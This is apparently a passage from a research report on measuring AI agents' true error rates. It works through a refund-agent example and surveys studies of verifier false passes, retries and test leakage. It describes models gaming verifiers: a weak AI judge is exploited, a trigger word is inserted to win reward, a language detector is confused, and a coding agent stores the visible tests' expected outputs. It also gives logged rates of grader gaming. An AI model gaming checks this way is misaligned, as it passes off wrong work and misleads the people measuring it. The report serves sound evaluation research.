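The false-pass rate f can also rise while the agent gets better. Suppose training had removed 75 of the 90 mistakes that the grader catches and changed nothing else. The agent would then make 25 mistakes per 1,000 cases, and the grader would pass 10 of them. f would be 40%, four times what it was, but the true error rate would be 2.5% and the measured error about 3.5%. A rising f is therefore a reason to stop using the old estimate of f, but it isn't evidence of reward hacking. To identify reward hacking, one has to know whether the agent makes more of the mistakes that the grader misses.

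### When the pass rate rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues worked out when training makes an agent worse while its reward goes up. Because their model has no false fails, right results make up p(1 − q) of all cases, where q is the wrong-pass share. Training raises p, and correctness falls at any moment when

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted results shift towards wrong ones. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more results overall. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises and correctness falls between some two points in training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment between them.

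If we count only accepted refunds, the retailer's agent is exactly at the balance point. It previously had 882 right results among 892 accepted refunds, and it now has 882 among 942. If the wrong-pass share had reached 7% at the same pass rate, only 876 accepted refunds would have been right.

Two effects determine whether q grows. Moya and colleagues call them hack bias and leakage. Hack bias arises because false passes contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted results, so a large share tends to reinforce itself. Leakage arises because a model's outputs share parameters. A change that makes right results more likely relative to rejected ones may also make false passes more likely relative to right results. For example, an agent that learns to close the ticket as soon as the payment goes through will leave fewer refunds unfinished but more cancellations undone.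 Leakage can also work in the other direction, and if it is strong enough, it shrinks q.

In the simplest case, there is one right answer, one false pass and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. In this case, the wrong-pass share grows if the model produces the false pass more often than the right answer, and shrinks if it doesn't. With three forgotten cancellations and two correct refunds, it would grow. Simulations with a simple one-decision learner showed a similar pattern. When 10% of accepted results were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

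Moya and colleagues also trained a very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. That makes f about 99%. The setup made this result likely, since the model had been trained on false passes before the reinforcement learning began and could copy one from every prompt, but it shows how far the acceptance rate can exceed the share of correct answers. When the researchers labelled a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the labels to make false passes less likely, 95.2% of test answers were correct.

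Without such labels, no one can detect the problem from the training record, since the record would look the same if every accepted result were correct. It follows that even a monitor given the information that false passes exist can't reliably pick them out, because for any accepted result, the record is consistent with a possible world in which it is wrong at least half the time. It also follows that no method that adjusts training from the record alone can guarantee fewer false passes without risking the loss of correct results.

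These limits apply to guarantees, so some monitors may still work on some tasks. Knowledge from outside the verifier can rule out some of the possible worlds. For example, if the retailer knows that nobody should receive both a refund and a replacement, it can search its shipping records for customers who got both.

The analysis also assumes that the verifier, the mix of requests and the definition of a right result stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who adds tests halfway through training. It assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, whereas real training takes finite steps on small samples. The refund grader plainly violates the assumption of no false fails. With false fails, right results can become less common even as false passes do too, for instance if the agent stops producing right results that the verifier rejects. The impossibility results still hold, because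 allowing false fails only adds possible worlds that a monitor could confuse.

### Training against AI judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the shift with judges that were not used in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. During training, a single AI judge decided which criteria each answer met. For evaluation only, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

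The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the model's answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria the model had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members.

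| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, then, most of the credit the model gained late in training was undeserved. The training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge in medicine, so the effect isn't limited to the 7-billion-parameter model.

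The 65% is the wrong-pass share among new credits, each for a single criterion, so it doesn't mean that 65% of answers were wrong or that f was 65%. It is probably an underestimate, because a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it. However, the panel consists of language models, which may make the same mistakes, and each configuration had only one training run.

The researchers also sorted the wrong credits by cause. About a third went to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. Another third went to claims that the answer only implied, and the rest to answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The model produced more and more of the near misses that the judge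 had accepted from the start, rather than finding a new exploit.

A more accurate judge can't remove false passes caused by a mistake in the rubric. Judges who had the rubric preferred the medical model trained under the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. If the business wanted good medical answers, many of these answers are false passes even though the judge applied its rubric correctly.

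Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as long as training was really helping. It tracked the panel's score closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and under the weak judge it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's score stopped improving. This is consistent with the impossibility proofs, which rule out a guarantee but allow a signal that happens to work on particular tasks.

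There is less evidence for agents that use tools, but Froger and colleagues report one clear incident. They trained an agent with an early version of the Gaia2 verifier as the reward. In search tasks, where a successful run needs only one action that changes anything, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complicated code. This overwhelmed the AI judge inside the verifier, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped the problem. The developers had to train against the verifier to find this fault.

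### A leaky test suite that did little damage

The best evidence against a large shift comes from Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). (This is not the Zhang of the retail counts.) Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds in writing before seeing the results. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Many faulty programs pass these tests. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem.

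Zhang trained two copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. The only difference was that one copy earned its reward from the original tests and the other from the additional ones. Zhang then had both copies attempt 292 problems they hadn't trained on, and graded both with the stricter tests.

The copy with the leaky tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward in training than the other copy, and it scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless effect. Both copies improved on the original model. The share of false passes among rewarded attempts was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. A pass rate based on the original tests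 was therefore too high from the start, and training didn't noticeably increase the error.

This happened even though the reward sometimes favoured wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every pass was false, so training reinforced only faulty code in those groups. Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model was already making. For 9 of 11 persistent faults, the untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained ones, once Zhang had applied the same leaky filter. For the most common fault, all 55 programs with confirmed errors were different, so the model wasn't repeating a single faulty program for credit.

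The results held up fairly well in two other model families, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters. Both also kept the held-out gap within the margin, and neither showed growth in false passes. Zhang then ran both for 800 steps and again found no growth in false passes in any of 12 runs, though only one family had enough statistical power to make that convincing. The design can't reliably detect held-out gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points. In an exploratory analysis, the first model improved less on held-out problems with leaky tests, but the difference was reversed in one of the other families.

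Zhang also examined the 2,821 apparent false passes in the first model's training and estimated that only about 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 60%) were faulty programs. The rest had other causes, such as an additional test that rejected correct code. Estimating f by comparing a weak check with a stricter one is therefore likely to count some of the stricter check's errors as false passes.

Although the wrong-pass share stayed level during training, f probably rose a little, by the same arithmetic as in the refund example. The pass rate rose, so there were slightly more false passes and fewer wrong programs overall. The wrong-pass share would therefore have been safer than f to carry over from the start of training to the end.

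The faults were also predictable. Before training, Zhang audited the problems by drawing 16 attempts at each from the model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Problems with more of these false passes also tended to have more rewarded false passes later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

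### Which errors an agent learns to exploit

Mahmoud's and Zhang's verifiers erred in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of different errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and built one flaw at a time into the verifier.

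When the verifier passed wrong answers or failed right ones at random, f stayed constant by construction. The models learned more slowly but mostly ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. Systematic false passes had very different effects. For one verifier that also accepted answers close to the right one, f rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt earned the same reward and progress stalled.

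Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier, according to figures compiled by Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The "Certainly" model put the word at the start of its answer and otherwise solved the problem normally, while the "python" model began to write imitation code and made up the output.

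The starting value of f did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the verifier's starting f, but the models ended up worse because the reward now pushed them to consistently over- or underestimate. For phrases that triggered acceptance, the outcome depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right.

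In one variant, the researchers replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one in every tenth step. This mostly fixed the stalling, but fixing the collapse required a perfect verifier in every second step. Yet in most cases f still rose to 100%, because the model learned to both solve the problem correctly and include the trigger. Such an agent might be excellent, but the flawed verifier would pass all of its remaining mistakes, so it couldn't be used to measure them.

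From 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find it and reproduce it. They call a systematic false pass exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The refund grader could have errors of each kind:

| Kind of error | Example | What happens to f | What happens to the agent |
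|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A software fault passes 5% of wrong refunds at random | Stays at 5% | Learns more slowly |
| Tied to particular cases | One coat has the wrong price on file | Changes little | Learns the wrong price for that coat, at worst |
| Exploitable | The grader never checks whether a replacement is still on order | Can rise towards 100% | Stalls or gets worse |

Zhang's leaky tests mostly belong in the middle row. An incorrect program that passes three weak tests on one problem doesn't help with the next problem, so the model has no general habit to learn. Mahmoud's weak judge had exploitable errors, because an answer that mentions the right topic without making the required point can earn credit on nearly any question. Other studies in the survey fit this pattern. When one AI judge tended to approve answers with stock openings, 94% of the trained model's outputs became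 "Thought Process:". When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the two studies differ in other ways. Mahmoud's model was about five times the size of Zhang's largest. Mahmoud measured errors as a share of new credits, which shows a change sooner than Zhang's measure, errors as a share of all rewarded attempts. Nobody has tested both kinds of verifier on the same model and task with the same measure.

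Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, come closest. They trained models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policies are small enough for a program to list every valid reason, so the researchers could log the exact true score of every explanation while training against a flawed verifier. One such verifier checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, and the model learned to cite nearly everything. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

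A verifier that used an outdated policy with one rule missing did no measurable harm to training. It still ranked better explanations above worse ones most of the time, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking. But it scored the final explanations more than 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. So a verifier can be good enough for training an agent but far too inaccurate for reporting the agent's error rate.

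Arunkumar and colleagues suggest checking, before training, how often a verifier prefers the worse of two answers and whether it tends to score too high or too low. In their experiments, this check predicted the kind of damage but not the amount. The damage from the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons was about 0.22 in the original runs but only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten replications on other hardware and models, and five attempts to explain the difference failed.

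Training can also remove false fails. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, so it initially failed nearly all correct answers. One model switched to Chinese. The other kept using English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The refund agent could similarly learn to avoid store credit, which the grader always fails, even when the customer would prefer it. If all 18 false fails disappeared this way, the pass rate would rise from 94.2% to 96.0%, giving a measured error rate of 4% while the true error rate remained 10%.

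### How much of this applies to current agents

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model above 4 billion. The model family matters. In one study, researchers fine-tuned six models on examples that included a little reward hacking, and two Qwen models went on to reward hack during reinforcement learning while Llama-3.1-8B did not. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents, so most of what is publicly known about the refund agent's situation comes from incidents like the one with Gaia2.

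Larger models could move the results in either direction. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but it can also find more ways to satisfy a check, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. In one study the survey covers, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its f was therefore 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one, even though no model had been trained against it.

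*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that accuracy figures from before training overstate how useful a verifier will be to the system that trains on it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For the retailer, this means people must label a fresh sample of the trained agent's refunds, including refunds the grader passed, because 60 of the 100 mistakes are now among those.

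## What happens when the agent can retry until it passes

A pass rate can also rise without any training. Many systems let an agent try again when a check rejects its work, and they deliver the first attempt that passes. Before its training, the refund agent got 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and the grader passed 10 of those. Suppose the retailer now has the agent draft each refund, runs the grader on the draft, and allows up to ten fresh attempts before it issues the refund. The agent and the grader are unchanged, and the agent still gets 100 refunds wrong, but the pass rate can rise from 89.2% to 96.5%.

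### How retries let wrong results through

Consider a case that the agent can't solve, so every attempt is wrong. The grader rejects each attempt with probability 1 − f. If its verdicts on different attempts are independent, it rejects all k of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that at least one attempt passes is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.10 and k = 10, this is 65%. If the agent can't solve any of the 100 cases it gets wrong, about 65 of them will still pass. With retries, nearly all the correct refunds that the grader would have rejected also pass, if those rejections are random too.

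| Attempts allowed | Wrong refunds that pass | Pass rate | Measured error | Wrong-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 19 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 41 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 65 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 88 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 8.9% |

The true error rate is 10% in every row, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The retailer should therefore keep the grader's verdict on every first attempt.

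### When attempts repeat the same mistake

The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting a wrong refund past the grader. But the retailer's grader is a program that always gives the same result for the same refund. If the agent also makes the same mistake every time, 10 wrong refunds pass on the first attempt and the other 90 never pass, however many attempts the retailer allows.

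Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the grader passes 20% of wrong attempts on half of the 100 cases and none on the other half. The average f is still 10%, but after ten attempts about 45 wrong refunds have passed instead of 65. Whenever f varies between cases, the total is lower than the formula gives for the same average f.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives examples of both models and graders repeating their mistakes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. Given ten attempts at each problem, it solves 61% of them at least once. That figure would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of one model's wrong answers were each marked correct by at least six of eight AI graders.

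If an AI judge's verdicts vary, an agent can submit the same wrong refund ten times and get ten chances to pass.

The formula can also give too low a number if the agent learns why its work failed the check, because it can then fix only what the check covers and leave the rest wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 449 real software problems. For each problem, one system wrote a fix and another wrote a test from the problem description. The fix passed the test in 229 cases, and 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the project's own hidden tests. In the other 220 cases, the model could revise its work for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passes, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests.

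So fixes that passed after revision were about three times as likely to be wrong as those that passed at once, partly because the remaining problems were harder. The revisions added only five correct fixes, because one of the eight good ones had been correct from the start and the process broke two others. Hiding the test from the model and telling it only whether it had passed didn't help much. In that setup, 14 fixes passed after revision, and 8 of them were wrong. These are small numbers from an older model, but nobody had trained it on the tests, so training can't explain the result.

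### The ceiling on resampling

Retries do help with cases that the agent sometimes gets right. Let r be the chance that a single attempt at a case is right, and s the share of right results that the grader accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability rs, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − r)f. Otherwise the grader rejects it and the agent tries again under the same odds. Whichever attempt passes first, the chance that it is right is

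rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

More attempts make it more likely that one passes, but they don't change the fraction of passing attempts that are correct, so the success rate can't exceed that fraction. If the agent gets a certain kind of refund right 30% of the time, one attempt yields an accepted, correct refund in 29% of cases. Ten attempts raise that to 80%. Unlimited attempts raise it only to 81%, and the other 19% of refunds pass but are wrong.

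How much the retailer gains from retries therefore depends on how the agent's mistakes are spread across cases. If the agent has a 90% chance of getting any refund right, ten attempts cut the true error rate from 10% to 1.1%. If it always gets the same 900 of 1,000 cases right and can never solve the other 100, the true error rate stays at 10%. The two agents have the same results in a table of first attempts. After ten attempts, the measured error rate is about 0% for the first agent and 3.5% for the second, which is below the true rate in both cases.

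Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. They let models resample until their programs passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP, then ran much larger test suites on those programs. The weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Several of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

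Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why. The model succeeded on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones, and about a quarter of wrong programs passed the ordinary tests. By the formula above, the ceiling is 96% on easy tasks but only 37% on hard ones. The model solves most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. They also tried adding a penalty for false passes. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all.

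The problem remains with stronger models than these older ones. Iyengar found that HumanEval's ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. But on a task that neither model can solve, ten independent attempts at those rates would produce at least one false pass 14% of the time for Vicuna-7B and 98% of the time for GPT-4o.

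Some verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and a business with time for more attempts can demand a higher score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. Let L be how many times likelier a right result is than a wrong one to get the verifier's very highest scores. As the required score and the number of attempts rise, success approaches

rL / (rL + 1 − r)

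Generating many attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one leads to the same limit. For the refunds the agent gets right 30% of the time, the limit is 81% if L is 10 and 98% if L is 100. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the verifier never gives its top scores to wrong results.

Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a limited number of attempts generally can't predict the limit, L. Success with few attempts depends on how well the verifier screens out the worst results, while success with many depends on how well it distinguishes among the best-looking ones. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers gave almost identical success up to three attempts and then diverged. If the retailer tests its system with three attempts per refund, it shouldn't assume that the trend will continue to thirty.

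They also prove that an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with the verifier's output as the reward, ends up producing the same mix of results as retrying until something passes. The ceiling may therefore apply to training too.

### Nearly full marks on the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far results on visible and hidden tests can diverge when coding agents revise large programs many times. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three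 in one query.

The study tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several models, in about 2,000 runs. An outer program repeatedly asked the agents for revisions. Two of the program's three search strategies used the visible score to decide which version to keep or develop further.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under all three search strategies, and weaker models generally had larger gaps than stronger ones. The gap also grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. With an R² of 0.21 (1 would be a perfect fit), program size is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run. The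 worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

More revisions didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. The trend was clearer in an earlier version of the study, which used 43 tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks on which the agent improved the visible score but not real performance rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100.

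### How much of the gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the visible and hidden scores the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the hidden tests check only what the specification requires, so a program written without gaming the visible tests should pass both sets. This argument shows that failures on the hidden tests are real, but it doesn't show what caused them.

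Tests that combine features are harder to pass. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of a flaw that its own visible test misses. If the flaws are independent, a hidden test that needs five features passes only 77% of the time. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates would be 23 points even if the agent had never seen the visible tests and had tried to implement every feature correctly.

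The study's results suggest that ordinary difficulty explains a good part of the gap. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have shrunk the gap if agents had merely been neglecting whatever the tests left out. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three of them. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to build. They also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, which they say is not deliberate reward hacking.

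The nearest thing to a control is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Its developers had used a different test suite, which contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but "an untested requirement" describes it better. The median gap for agents on the same task under one search strategy was 55 points. This comparison can't show whether the extra 40 points came from optimising against the visible tests or from the agents' much smaller effort.

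*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of 154 programming problems with some tests held back, is also evidence that not every such gap is cheating. The paper classified the solutions of three coding agents. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. It classified four of these as honest attempts, three as shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and two as reward hacking. Three other shortcuts passed the hidden tests as well, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that a program is correct. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which used visible and hidden tests to look for cheating, had an AI monitor inspect the code instead of relying on the difference in scores.

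Still, some of the *SpecBench* gap is plainly reward hacking. In one run on the C compiler task, the agent produced a program that simply stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program selected the later version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

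The same selection can widen the gap even when every version is an honest attempt. If the outer program keeps whichever version scores highest on the visible tests, it favours versions whose remaining faults those tests happen to miss. Retrying until a single check passes has the same effect. The gap is therefore probably a mixture of hard tests, selection and some deliberate exploits, in proportions that nobody has measured. A business estimating its true error rate can count all three, since each produces work that passes but is wrong. To fix the problem, though, it needs to know the cause, because a rule against cheating won't help an agent that can't make the features work together.

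### How often evaluators have caught agents cheating

Hamin and Edelman report some frequencies of outright cheating in the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's own evaluations. They used an AI tool to search past logs and counted the runs in which the agent succeeded because it had cheated. They distinguish solution contamination from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a fault in the scoring.

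| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (cybersecurity) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They also leave out honest mistakes that passed, so they can't be used in place of f.

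Cheating accounts for a larger share of successes than of all logs. If agents passed 40% of the CVE-Bench runs, for instance, the 4.8% of logs with successful cheating would make up 12% of passes. Retries would give agents more chances to cheat. If each attempt had a 4.8% chance of a successful cheat, ten independent attempts would include at least one 39% of the time.

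## When test cases have leaked into training

An agent can learn the answers to a test in training, so it doesn't need to look them up. Suppose the retailer considers replacing its refund agent and tries another vendor's agent on 1,000 old refund requests. Neither company realises that the vendor trained its agent on 300 of those requests. The agent gets 285 of the 300 right, but only 525 of the other 700. It scores 81%, so its measured error is 19%, but it will get about 25% of next month's requests wrong.

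If c is the share of test cases that leaked, then

measured success = c × (success on seen cases) + (1 − c) × (success on new cases)

If 30% of the test cases leaked into training (c = 0.3), and the agent succeeds on 95% of the leaked cases and 75% of the rest, its measured success rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.81. This is 6 points above its success rate on the cases that didn't leak. The example assumes a perfect grader, so the whole error comes from the leak. Auditing the results by hand wouldn't reveal it, because the agent really did get 810 of the 1,000 requests right.

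The same 81% can mean very different things. If the agent gets 95% of seen cases right, its error on new cases depends on c as follows:

| Leaked share (c) | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 52% |

A retailer that knew only c could still put an upper limit on the agent's error rate on new requests. Even if the agent got all 300 seen requests right, it must have got at least 510 of the 700 new ones right, so its error rate on them is at most about 27%.

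The difference in accuracy between seen and new cases measures the leak's effect only if both groups are equally hard. If the 300 leaked requests were easy and the agent would have got 85% of them right anyway, it would have scored 78% overall without the leak, so the leak added 3 points instead of 6. Measuring the true effect would require an identical agent that had never seen those requests.

### Five routes to the agent

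Before reinforcement learning, a model usually goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict large amounts of text, and fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. A test case can leak at any of these three stages, or during the test.

| Route | What reaches the agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Test questions or answers from public pages | The retailer once published sample cases with the correct decisions |
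| Fine-tuning examples | A worked answer to imitate | The vendor used transcripts of the same old requests |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | The case and a reward, but no worked answer | The training tasks and the test came from the same export of tickets |
| Near-duplicates | A different case with the same template or customer | The same customer returned another coat for the same reason |
| Search during the test | The answer, while the agent is working | The old ticket still contains the human worker's decision |

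A filter for exact copies will miss near-duplicates. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted this kind of leak in synthetic tables and asked coding agents to build prediction models. In one task, the number to predict depended partly on the listed features and partly on a fixed offset for the person or device behind each row. The same people or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so a model could look up the offset. In another task, test rows had near-copies in the training data with the same answer. When agents exploited the shortcuts in these two tasks, their models' median prediction error was about 1.0 higher on fresh data than on the public test, compared with 0.01 in other runs.

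A refund agent could similarly learn that one customer tends to return worn clothes. This would help with her next request but not with a new customer's. Whether it makes the test misleading depends on how many of next month's requests come from customers who appeared in the agent's training data.

Leaks through search are the easiest to count, because the agent's log lists the pages it opened. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, a web-searching agent, on six sets of medical questions. On an older set called MedMCQA, the agent came across the answers to 24% of the questions. The published counts imply that it got about 5% of those questions wrong and 15% of the rest, for a measured error rate of 13% overall.

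The share of leaked questions depends on the agent as well as the test. On MedQA, another test set, Tongyi found the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

Simple comparisons can make leakage appear to lower scores. On MedQA, Tongyi scored 88% on questions for which its search results included dataset or exam sites, and 93% on the others, probably because it searched more when a question was hard.

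### Why c is hard to find out

Measuring c for a training leak requires comparing the test with the training data, which developers of leading models rarely publish. Even with the data, it wouldn't always be clear which cases to count. The data may include a problem without its solution, or a release note that reveals one important detail.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, in February 2026 because some of its tests were flawed and solutions had leaked into training. To look for flawed tests, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details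 that were not in the description, and in 18.8% they checked for additional features that were not in it.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that its model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may have flaws too, but probably fewer of the kind that make a task nearly impossible.

The flawed tests also helped expose the leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the release notes. A leak can therefore raise a score by helping the agent pass a flawed test, even if it doesn't make the agent better at fixing software.

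OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the original fix from a short piece of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave exact line numbers. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much in its questions. These examples prove that some tasks leaked, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many, so c remains unknown even here. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice because of broken tasks.

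### Completing a test question from memory

An older way to look for leaks is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Those models are now obsolete, and writing a matching test takes a lot of work.

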